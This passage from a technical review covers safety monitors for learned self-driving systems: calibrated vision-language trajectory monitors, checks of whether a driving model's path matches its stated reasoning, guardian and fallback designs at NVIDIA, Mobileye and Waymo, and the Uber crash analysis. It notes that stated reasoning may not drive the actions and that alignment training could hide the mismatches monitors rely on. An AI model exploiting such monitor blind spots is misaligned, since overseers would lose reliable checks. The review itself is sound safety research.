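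Extra reasoning time improved the descriptions of hazards only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 at high effort scored 0.87 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in a tenth of the time. The size of the hazard in the image mattered more. Across all models, only 1.4% of fire descriptions were in the lowest-scoring quarter, compared with 64% of descriptions of a diver's flag, a small marker showing that people are underwater.

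## Vision-language monitors for planned driving trajectories

A car in traffic cannot wait as long for a language model as a slowing drone can. The danger also often depends on how other road users will respond to the car's planned path, which distance rules and object detectors predict poorly. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and outputs text, might assess the path directly. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) drew the planned path onto the front camera image and asked a VLM whether the path was SAFE or UNSAFE. The monitor requires no information about the planner, so it could check any primary controller.

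Marques and colleagues recorded paths planned by SimLingo, a learned driving model, in the CARLA simulator. They used three families of scenarios from a benchmark presented in *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) for testing driving models on situations missing from their training. In these scenarios, a vehicle ahead brakes hard, pedestrians walk in the car's lane, or a wall blocks the road. Four out of five walls show a full-size picture of a road. In Gerstenecker and colleagues' own tests, SimLingo collided in 87% of the runs that had pedestrians in the lane.

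Marques and colleagues tested how well two open models with about eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2, flag unsafe paths. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision. When asked directly, Qwen flagged only 4.6% of the unsafe paths and Cosmos 39.1%, against a target of 90%.

### From a one-word answer to a calibrated one

Marques and colleagues left both VLMs unchanged and added three steps.

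The first is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state just before it answers. This state is a long vector of numbers, e. The probe estimates the probability of a collision as

p = σ(w · e + b),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights w and the constant b come from 19,528 camera frames with known outcomes.

The next step sets separate thresholds for the safe and unsafe labels. A label's score is 1 minus the probability the probe assigns to it, and the rank rule used for the taxiing aircraft turns past scores into a threshold. A single threshold for both labels would mostly reflect the safe paths, because they are more common. About 16% of the test paths were unsafe, so a monitor that was right about 95% of safe paths but only 64% of unsafe ones would still be right about 90% of all paths. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive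 conformal predictors*, showed that ranking scores separately for each class limits the error rate within that class.

If engineers have 99 unsafe calibration paths and want to miss at most 10% of unsafe paths, they set the threshold at the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.97, the answer includes UNSAFE whenever the probe estimates a collision probability of at least 3%. If the threshold for safe paths is 0.20, the answer includes SAFE up to a collision probability of 20%. A path with a 10% collision probability therefore gets both labels. The monitor raises an alarm whenever the answer includes UNSAFE.

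The last step adapts these thresholds to the scene, because some collisions are harder to recognise than others. The software compresses each internal state to a point on a two-dimensional map and gives each calibration frame the weight

exp(−d/h),

where d is its distance from the current scene and h is the bandwidth. With a very large bandwidth, all frames count almost equally and the thresholds barely depend on the scene, as *Conformal prediction with local weights* (2023) explains. Marques and colleagues set h to 0.4 times the median distance, so a frame at the median distance counts about 8% as much as one at the same point. The local threshold is the weighted 90th percentile of the scores in each class.

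A local threshold alone has no guarantee, so Marques and colleagues correct it with 5,606 separate frames, following *Split Localized Conformal Prediction* (2022). They calculate how far each frame's score lies above or below its local threshold, apply the rank rule to these differences, and add the result to the threshold. They do this separately for safe and unsafe paths.

### What each step contributes

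The researchers also removed one component at a time. The table gives the share of paths that each version flagged.

| Version | Qwen: unsafe paths | Qwen: safe paths | Cosmos: unsafe paths | Cosmos: safe paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-word answer | 4.6% | 0.3% | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Full method | 89.6% | 51.8% | 88.4% | 44.5% |
| Without the probe | 99.2% | 95.6% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| One threshold for both classes | 70.9% | 15.4% | 66.7% | 11.9% |
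| Without weighting by similarity | 77.5% | 27.7% | 80.5% | 30.4% |
| Weighting without the two-dimensional map | 84.3% | 41.6% | 82.4% | 37.9% |

The probe makes the monitor usable. Without it, the method used the VLMs' own probabilities for the two answers and flagged almost every path. Much of the rise from 4.6% to 89.6% therefore comes from training a classifier on recorded outcomes, including 2,615 frames with unsafe paths, rather than from calibration alone.

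Separate thresholds matter because the version with a shared threshold missed about 30% of unsafe paths. That version had a much lower false alarm rate but did not meet the requirement.

The benefit of weighting similar scenes is less clear. Weighting raised Qwen's detection rate by 12 percentage points, but it also raised the false alarm rate by 24. Raising more alarms, even at random, would have produced some of the extra detections. If the version without weighting also raised an alarm at random on a third of the paths it had let through, it would flag the same share of safe paths as the full method and 85% of unsafe ones. The full method flags 89.6% of unsafe paths, but a lower threshold without weighting might have done as well.

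### Why no guarantee covers every scene

The 10% limit on missed collisions is an average. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but could be wrong for every patient under 25. Similarly, a monitor could catch every collision with pedestrians and braking cars, miss 30% of those with walls, and still meet the limit if the three were equally common.

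Finite data cannot provide a useful guarantee for each individual scene without further assumptions, although engineers would prefer one. Two camera images are practically never identical, so the calibration data contain no outcome for exactly the current scene. Even if similar scenes all ended safely, this one could be an exception, and the calibration data would look the same either way. To be right at least 90% of the time even if this scene is an exception, the monitor must include UNSAFE among its predicted labels at least 90% of the time. Vovk proved that this holds for every label and practically every scene, so a monitor with such a guarantee would flag at least 90% of safe paths.

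A guarantee for every group that makes up at least 5% of scenes is not much easier to achieve. Barber and colleagues show that no method does substantially better than cutting the overall error limit to 5% of its value, here from 10% to 0.5%. Engineers can still get a useful guarantee for groups they choose in advance, which *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists as an alternative. For example, they could calibrate separately for night driving if they had recorded enough dangerous paths at night.

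Even the average guarantee does not strictly apply to this experiment, because it assumes that frames are exchangeable. The 40,455 frames came from 90 drives through 30 scenarios, and frames from the same drive resemble each other. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) derives a valid rule for grouped data, in which the number of groups matters more than the number of frames. With a 10% limit, the rule needs at least nine groups to be useful. The correction used 5,606 frames, about as many as four average scenarios produced.

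Marques and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Because of it, their detection rates are experimental results near the target and do not confirm a guarantee. They kept all runs of a scenario together when dividing the data, so the test scenarios were new to the monitor, but those scenarios came from the same three families as the training ones. Fail2Drive also includes scenarios outside these families, such as animals on the road and altered construction sites.

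All three families also put a physical obstacle in front of the car. A LiDAR detector like the one in Perception Simplex should find a wall whatever picture is on it, so the experiment does not show that a VLM catches dangers that a distance rule with good sensors would miss. Marques and colleagues suggest testing failures to yield or to obey traffic lights, but expect reliable labels to be hard to obtain.

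### False alarms on an ordinary road

About one in six test paths was unsafe, a far higher share than on a real road. Suppose instead that one path in 1,000 is unsafe and the measured rates stay the same. Then 100 out of 100,000 paths are unsafe.

| Monitor | Unsafe paths flagged | Safe paths flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, one-word answer | 5 | 300 | 1.5% |
| Cosmos, one-word answer | 39 | 1,898 | 2.0% |
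| Qwen, calibrated | 90 | 51,748 | 0.17% |
| Cosmos, calibrated | 88 | 44,456 | 0.20% |

The calibrated Qwen monitor has a false alarm rate of 51.8%, so a car that braked at every alarm would brake for about half of its safe paths. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8%, at the same detection rate, for one alarm in ten to be right.

The false-alarm rate in real driving might be lower than in the test, because the safe paths came from drives through staged hazards. Some false alarms may also have been early warnings, since a path that leads to a collision after three seconds counts as safe under the 2.5-second definition.

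The absence of an alarm is more informative, since only about one unflagged path in 4,600 is unsafe in this example. The monitor could therefore help decide which paths need no further check, but it is too unreliable to control the brakes alone.

### What an answer with both labels could trigger

Qwen's answer contained both labels on 37.6% of test frames, and Cosmos's did on 33.6%. These mixed answers made up about 65% of each monitor's alarms. Marques and colleagues suggest that a mixed answer could trigger a different response than an answer of UNSAFE alone.

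Because these answers are so frequent, the response to them must be mild. A rule layer could brake only for UNSAFE, but release the throttle or require a longer following distance for both labels. The rule layer would still control braking, and the monitor could only make it more cautious.

But the 10% limit counts an answer with both labels as a detection. If the car then only releases the throttle and this does not prevent the collision, the limit on missed detections does not bound the number of crashes. The rule layer could also request another path from the planner, but repeated proposals would again make it more likely that an unsafe one gets through.

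An answer can also be empty when neither label passes its threshold. Under Marques and colleagues' rule, an empty answer raises no alarm because it does not include UNSAFE. A cautious designer would treat it as an alarm, since the path fits neither class well.

The rule layer would still need its own distance check. A fixed limit of 2.5 seconds, like the two-second rule tested with LMDrive, gives too little warning of a stationary obstacle at high speeds. Marques and colleagues ran the monitor on recorded frames, so their experiment does not test any response.

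### Comparing a path with the stated reasoning

Some driving models describe a manoeuvre before they plan it, so a monitor can check the description as well as the path. Alpamayo 1.5, an open vision-language-action model (VLA) from NVIDIA, writes a sentence such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red" and then outputs a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Its predecessor works the same way, and *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) explains that the written reasoning is an input to the component that computes the final path.

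In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) built a monitor that checks whether the planned path carries out the model's stated manoeuvre. Li and colleagues' monitor for LMDrive similarly checks the path, but against the navigation command, which comes from outside the model.

Yu and colleagues collected DriveAlignBench, a dataset of 150 pairs of statements and paths. The pairs came from simulated drives through scenes reconstructed from real recordings, which the researchers selected for variety. They judged a statement reliable if the camera images supported it, the manoeuvre was safe, and the reason given justified the manoeuvre.

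Fifty of the statements, a third of the total, failed. Of these, 43 relied on something the images did not support, such as a vehicle "directly ahead" that was in the next lane. Statements about keeping the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, compared with only 16 of 42 for changing lanes and 3 of 8 for yielding. The statements were thus least reliable in situations where a mistake could easily involve another vehicle.

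| Statement and path | Pairs | Unsafe paths |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable statement, matching path | 74 | 2 |
| Reliable statement, inconsistent path | 26 | 7 |
| Unreliable statement | 50 | 8 |

Among the reliable statements, 27% of inconsistent paths were unsafe, compared with 3% of matching ones. Inconsistency is therefore a warning sign, although most inconsistent paths were harmless. Only nine paths were unsafe, and seven of them were inconsistent, so the true share of unsafe paths that are inconsistent could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%. One researcher labelled most of the pairs alone, while a second independently labelled ten of them and disagreed on one reliability label.

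### How lane information improves the check

A statement such as "nudge left" describes movement relative to the lane, while a path is a list of coordinates. In one case, Alpamayo's stated plan was to nudge left around a bin, but its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the direction the car was facing because the road curved right. Within the lane, the car moved left as stated, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

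Yu and colleagues gave each statement and path to a judge, an AI model that scores their agreement from 1 to 5. The monitor raises an alarm at a score of 1 or 2. One version gives the judge only the car's coordinates and motion, and the lane-aware version adds the car's position relative to the lane on a detailed map. The researchers compared them by F1,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of alarms that are right and R is the share of inconsistent paths found. The table shows the middle of three runs for each judge.

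| Judge | F1 without lane information | F1 with lane information | Inconsistent paths found (of 26) | Matching paths flagged (of 74) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 23 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 21 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 21 | 4 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 23 | 22 |

The last two columns show results for the lane-aware version. The smallest judge with lane information did better than the strongest judge without it, so adding lane information helped more than using a stronger model. A simpler monitor that matched phrases against fixed types of movement scored only 0.38.

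The same problem complicates an apparently worse result from Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026). In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, they found that Alpamayo 1.5 went in the stated direction, left or right, in only 71 of 155 scenes. They judged direction by the path's final sideways position, without using the shape of the lane, so curves in the road may explain some of the apparent contradictions.

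With every judge, the lane-aware monitor flagged all seven unsafe paths that were inconsistent with reliable statements. It also flagged 18 to 38 of the 91 safe paths. If one path in 1,000 were unsafe, only about 0.4% of the best version's alarms would be for unsafe paths. Lane information gave no clear advantage on 15 unsafe paths that the researchers picked from especially hazardous scenes. The monitors with AI judges flagged 7 to 10 of these paths, whether or not they had lane information.

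Speed is another obstacle, because Alpamayo makes a new plan every tenth of a second. The lane-aware monitor typically took 30.5 seconds with Qwen3.5-4B, so the car would have finished the 6.4-second path long before the answer came. DeepSeek took 3.75 seconds. Jev, a decision model, took about 0.1 seconds but raised the most false alarms.

The right threshold depends on what an alarm triggers. If the lane-aware monitor raises an alarm only at a score of 1, 77% to 88% of its alarms are correct, but it finds at most 42% of inconsistent paths. Yu and colleagues suggest this setting for disruptive responses such as a fallback manoeuvre. At a threshold of 4, it finds at least 92% of inconsistent paths, but fewer than half of its alarms are correct, which is good enough only for logging plans for later review. With Qwen3.5-4B as the judge, requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of correct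 alarms from 58% to 88% but reduced the share of inconsistent paths found from 88% to 60%.

### Dangers that a consistency check misses

A path can match the model's statement and still be dangerous. This was true of two of the nine unsafe paths with reliable statements and five of the 15 from hazardous scenes. The monitor also has measurements of the car's own motion but not of other road users, so it cannot properly check a statement that the car will keep its distance from the vehicle ahead.

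Unreliable statements leave a larger gap. Suppose the model overlooks a pedestrian, writes that it will keep its lane, and plans a path straight ahead. The statement and the path match, so even a perfect consistency monitor would not flag the path. In the study, people removed unreliable statements before the test, but a car would need to do this automatically. Of the 17 unsafe paths across all 150 pairs, only seven were inconsistent with a reliable statement.

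Agreement also does not show that the reasoning determined the path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can compute its action without using its stated reasoning and still produce an explanation that fits. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in a driving model called ORION. ORION's statements agreed with its actions more often than Alpamayo's did, but replacing its reasoning with one meaningless repeated word shortened the planned path by about twice as much as inserting reasoning that had previously made the car brake.

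The meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning affected its driving. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted statements about a nonexistent car into that reasoning, the vehicle travelled 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds. They caution that the simulator's unfamiliar images may have exaggerated the effect. Using real driving recordings, Manalu and colleagues found that changing the meaning of the reasoning moved the path at most about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras.

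A consistency monitor can work even if the reasoning does not control the path, as long as mismatches between the two are more common when the path is dangerous. If the path always followed the reasoning, the monitor would never find a mismatch, and every mistake in the reasoning would carry over into the path undetected. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1.5 to improve the agreement between its reasoning and its path. Such training may make the model drive better, but it could also remove the mismatches that reveal a dangerous path without making the path safer.

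## Commercial cars that run a learned driver beside rule-based checks

NVIDIA, Mobileye and Waymo use learned models to drive, and each adds a separate check before the car acts on a model's output. They describe these checks in blog posts, presentations and safety reports, which mix engineering detail with promotion.

### NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz

The Mercedes-Benz CLA runs two NVIDIA driving software stacks in parallel. According to NVIDIA's announcement, an end-to-end stack handles the core driving, using a learned model to turn sensor data into a path, while a classical stack adds redundancy and guardrails. The end-to-end stack is therefore the primary controller.

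A third component chooses between the two. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, called it the "policy and safety evaluator" at the CES trade show in January 2026. According to TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026), Huang said the evaluator returns to the simpler guardrail system when confidence is low. A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief shows the car's controls receiving either a validated plan from the learned model or a fallback plan. It also has one block for anomalies and uncertainty and another for safety guardrails. This suggests that a learned monitor and a rule envelope both influence which plan is used, but NVIDIA does not explain how it combines them.

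Huang did not define confidence, and the possible measures fail in different ways. A network's own probability estimates can stay high in a scene unlike its training data, while an anomaly score can rise because of something harmless. If the evaluator compares the two stacks' plans, a disagreement does not show which plan is wrong. NVIDIA does not state the threshold, the false alarm rate, how often the classical stack takes over, or when the learned stack regains control.

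The classical stack may also rely on learning. In June 2026, NVIDIA described its guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking and the perception that builds a model of the car's surroundings. But the perception module in NVIDIA's safety report combines conventional signal processing with neural networks, and the driving software runs more than 20 such networks at once. If the guardrails use this module, they apply fixed rules to learned inputs. NVIDIA does not specify which perception components the two stacks share.

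For now, the last fallback is the human driver. At Level 2 of driving automation, the driver must supervise constantly. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request, and at Level 4, the car needs no driver within set conditions. NVIDIA calls its current production software "Level 2++", a marketing term for a system that still needs supervision. The safety report says the system should hand control to the driver if, for example, heavy rain impairs the sensors, and should come to a safe stop if it detects significant danger. For Levels 3 and 4, NVIDIA sets the harder requirement that the car keep operating safely after a failure until it reaches a state of minimal risk.

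*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes BMW's first Level 3 system, explains why the step from Level 2 is so large. A driver cannot correct a lane-keeping system that suddenly steers as hard as it can, so engineers limit its steering force with a simple rule that needs no complex perception. They leave milder errors to the driver and can test on the road whether those errors are rare enough, for example one in 1,000 hours. According to the paper, this division fails from Level 3 upwards because the driver is no longer a dependable fallback. A good record in supervised cars would therefore be weak evidence that NVIDIA's evaluator can work safely without a supervising driver.

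Yu and colleagues compared Alpamayo's stated reasoning with its planned paths, but it is also unclear how much of that model drives the CLA. TechInformed described Alpamayo as one of the two stacks in the car. But according to The Week's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang launches Alpamayo, new AI platform for self‑driving cars* (2026), NVIDIA meant Alpamayo to be a "teacher" in the cloud, with smaller versions eventually running in cars. NVIDIA, which uses the written reasoning in its safety validation work, also distinguishes the model deployed in a car from a larger teacher in its description of Alpamayo 2 Super. Published tests of the large model may therefore not apply to the network in the CLA.

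The outside evidence NVIDIA cites covers other parts of the system, and NVIDIA reports no result from it on whether the evaluator switches at the right moment. The certification company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's operating system to the strictest integrity level of ISO 26262. TÜV Rheinland assessed the driving software against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems. Mercedes-Benz's active safety features contributed to the CLA's top safety score.

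### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

Suppose a car's camera, radar and LiDAR each decide whether to brake, and each is wrong with probability ε. If the car brakes whenever any one of them requests it, unnecessary braking is about three times as likely as with a single sensor (Driving Vision News, *Mobileye CEO Presentation*, 2025). The majority vote from responsibility-sensitive safety fails only when at least two sensors are wrong, which has a probability of about 3ε² if their errors are independent.

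A majority vote needs a yes-or-no question. If three systems each plan a path around a parked truck, one might pass it on the left, another might pass it on the right, and the third might stop behind it. All three paths may be safe although no two agree, and averaging the first two would steer the car into the truck. Mobileye (2024) gives the shape of the car's lane as a practical example. An error in the lane shape also affects the safe-distance formula, because the car has to know which vehicles are in its lane.

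Mobileye's solution is to give the three subsystems different jobs:

1. The primary, a complete driving system, proposes a path.
2. The guardian judges whether that path is valid, without proposing one of its own.
3. If the guardian accepts the path, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car follows the path of the fallback, a second complete driving system.

The guardian thus turns an open question into a yes-or-no one. For a decision such as braking, the rule gives the same result as a majority vote. If the camera is the primary and the radar is the guardian, the car follows them when they agree and follows the LiDAR when they don't.

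The table shows every combination of errors. A wrong guardian either accepts a bad path or rejects a good one.

| Subsystems that are wrong | Guardian's verdict | Path the car follows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accept | Primary | Correct |
| Primary | Reject | Fallback | Correct |
| Guardian | Reject | Fallback | Correct |
| Fallback | Accept | Primary | Correct |
| Primary and guardian | Accept | Primary | Wrong |
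| Primary and fallback | Reject | Fallback | Wrong |
| Guardian and fallback | Reject | Fallback | Wrong |
| All three | Accept | Primary | Wrong |

The car can therefore tolerate an error in any one subsystem, but not errors in two at once. If each subsystem is wrong with probability ε and the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong path is 3ε² − 2ε³. For ε = 1/1,000, that is about three in a million. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, presents a theorem that the combined error is of order ε², as in a majority vote.

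Mobileye's fallback is another full driving system that can be wrong, unlike the verified fallback in Simplex. Under the published rule, nothing checks the fallback's path before the car follows it. The protection is statistical and depends on all three error rates.

In practice, the guardian's two kinds of error will rarely be equally common, because its threshold trades one against the other. Let p and f be the probabilities that the primary and the fallback are wrong, m the guardian's missed detection rate and r its false alarm rate. If the errors are independent, the chance that the car follows a wrong path is

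pm + p(1 − m)f + (1 − p)rf.

The first term covers bad paths the guardian accepts, the second covers bad paths it rejects when the fallback is also wrong, and the third covers good paths it replaces with bad ones. The values below are invented, with p = 0.1% throughout.

| Design | m | r | f | Wrong paths per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | – | – | – | 1,000 |
| Equal error rates | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3 |
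| Lenient guardian | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 102 |
| Strict guardian | 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% | 102 |
| Strict guardian, weaker fallback | 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 1,010 |

In the last row, the guardian almost never accepts a bad path, yet the car does slightly worse than with the primary alone. This is because the guardian rejects one good path in ten, and the system that then takes over is ten times as likely to be wrong as the primary. Mobileye's lecture and the accompanying article give no values for these rates and no criterion for what makes a path valid. The rule also has no memory, so as written it returns control to the primary as soon as the guardian accepts one of the primary's paths. Mobileye does not mention a delay or margin to stop the car from alternating between two paths.

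### The saving in test data

The BMW framework calculates how much redundancy can reduce testing, using the example of three sensors that vote on whether to brake for a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. Adjusting for the small sample, the framework estimates their failure probabilities at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. The chance that at least two fail together is then about 1.1 in 100,000. Engineers who tested only the complete system would need about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate.

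Mobileye makes a similar claim for its separate camera and radar-LiDAR subsystems. According to its *True Redundancy*, each subsystem needs tens of thousands of hours of data to validate, whereas a system that combines the sensors earlier would need hundreds of millions. As with the majority vote in responsibility-sensitive safety, this reduction depends on the subsystems making independent errors, which testing each one separately cannot confirm.

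Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also offer a mathematical argument against training one network on all the sensors. In their example, two sensors are easy to learn from and the third, which stands for the camera, is hard. Each sensor is wrong with probability ε. A single network soon learns to use the two easy sensors, which disagree in about 2ε of cases. Guessing in those cases leaves an error rate of about ε. The third sensor could break the tie, but only these rare disagreements provide a training signal for using it. The network's error rate therefore stays at ε for about 1/ε times as long as it would take to learn from the third sensor alone. Three separately trained networks with a majority vote easily reach an error of order ε².

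This is a sound reason to expect trouble, but the example has only a few variables, each +1 or −1, and the presentation includes no corresponding test on driving data. Mobileye used the example to argue against end-to-end driving in a lecture comparing its approach with Tesla's and Waymo's. Mobileye still accepts an end-to-end network as one redundant component, where a higher failure rate matters less.

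### Mobileye's safety criteria and outside review

*The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) sets two targets. The mean time between failures must be at least as long as for human drivers, and the system must eliminate unreasonable risk, with the company open about where it draws that line. How Mobileye counts failures affects how easy the first target is to meet. It counts a perception mistake as an error only if the mistake inevitably leads to a crash. If the car overlooked a pedestrian who then stepped back onto the pavement, the mistake would presumably not count.

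In May 2026, Mobileye announced that TÜV SÜD had formally recommended its safety management system, though the headline described this more broadly as certification of its "AV safety approach" for Level 4 (Mobileye, 2026). A safety management system governs how a company organises its safety work, so the recommendation does not measure how often the guardian is wrong. Mobileye's January 2026 business overview still listed removing safety drivers from its programme with Volkswagen as a step that would begin that year. The published case for the three-part design therefore rests on the theorem and its assumptions, without a measured failure rate for the combined system.

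### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo trains large teacher models and transfers what they learn to smaller student models that can run in a car. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that a separate onboard validation layer verifies the trajectories the learned model generates.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". These checks resemble a rule envelope, though Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

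The two descriptions are compatible if people wrote the limits and use a learned model to check whether a trajectory will break them. Simple arithmetic can show whether a path requires harder braking than the tyres allow, but checking whether the car will yield properly to a cyclist requires predicting what the cyclist will do. The second check is only as reliable as that prediction, and Waymo does not identify which checks use learned predictions.

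Waymo calls the validation layer independent, but the layer may use signals from the model it checks. A passage from Waymo's AI blog, quoted in the online discussion *AI driver learns in simulated environments*, describes a component called the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, generates the car's trajectories and produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relied on these signals to locate a pedestrian, it could miss a pedestrian that the model also missed. It might instead use them only to supplement its own perception. Waymo's posts do not make clear which it does.

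Waymo's descriptions also leave out what happens after the layer rejects a proposal. The layer could brake, substitute a stored path or request another proposal from the learned model, and these options carry different risks. Waymo publishes no rejection threshold, rejection rate or rule for returning control.

Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space. Its own model, trained with Google's Gemini, therefore only gives the driving software hints, such as what a police officer's hand signals mean. A separate model, the Waymo Critic, looks for bad driving in simulations and in records of road trips, and engineers use its findings to improve later versions of the driving software.

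### Fleet mileage and tests of the check alone

Waymo has driven more than 200 million driverless miles, by far the most of the three, and says its safety data show that its cars already make roads safer. These data are evidence about the whole system, and the same crash record could come from a validation layer that prevents many collisions or from a learned driver so good that the layer rarely has to act. The mileage is also less than 1% of the thirty billion miles that the developers of responsibility-sensitive safety thought would be needed to demonstrate safety by test driving.

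Engineers can measure what a check contributes by running the same driving software with and without it. *SafetyNet* (2021) reports such a test in simulation for a learned planner with a fallback layer. The layer reduced collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%, but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. The paper also lists the main reasons for switching to the fallback path, including leaving the drivable surface, coming too close to other road users and requiring impossibly abrupt steering. NVIDIA, Mobileye and Waymo could publish the same kinds of figures without revealing how their models work.

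## Three self-driving incidents outside the layers' assumptions

Companies publish little about how their safety layers behave in service, so much of the detailed evidence comes from accident investigations. Investigators have reconstructed, second by second, how an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 and how a Cruise robotaxi dragged another in 2023. The main source for the third incident, in which Waymo robotaxis blocked streets during a power cut in 2025, is Waymo's own account.

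### Uber's delayed braking and Volvo's inactive system

On the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. Uber's driving software was the primary controller, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency. The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking turned off whenever Uber's software was driving.

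In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct what the software did.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path | None |
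| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plan to steer around it |
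| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path | Emergency: software withholds braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert, plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software failed to predict that she would cross. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate which way she was moving. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a bicycle would travel along its lane. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it tracked them while consistently classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. The situation was not unusual, since Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks.

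The emergency rule worsened the effects of the late prediction. The software declared an emergency when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. It then withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber added this delay because false alarms could have caused violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed if that would prevent the collision. If it would not, the software only sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, even though hard braking could still have made the impact less severe.

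Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the collision. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Under the existing limits, braking would have taken more than a second to reach full strength, and the car would still have hit the woman at more than 30 mph. Uber later allowed braking to build up at 20 m/s² per second, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 mph. These rough estimates exclude any lag in the brakes and the extra time she would have had to move out of the way.

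Better prediction would have helped more. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. In Uber's own simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the collision.

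Volvo's emergency braking might also have prevented the collision. Volvo and Uber had considered it incompatible with Uber's system, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. With its braking system active, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed Volvo designed the pedestrian function to handle. But in a British track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard Volvo also either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

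The engineers had thus foreseen that the layers could conflict, so they turned one of them off to prevent it and relied on the operator in its place. She spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. An attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve before the crash site.

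Changing the handover alone would probably have made little difference. The operator received no alert when the one-second delay began, but one would have come only 0.2 seconds before she looked up. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each test car. It also resolved the conflict between its system and Volvo's by changing its radar frequencies and working with Volvo on a rule for which system's braking command takes priority, so both systems could run together.

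### Cruise's fallback with a pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath. Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, and filed the results with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from the law firm's report and Exponent's analysis.

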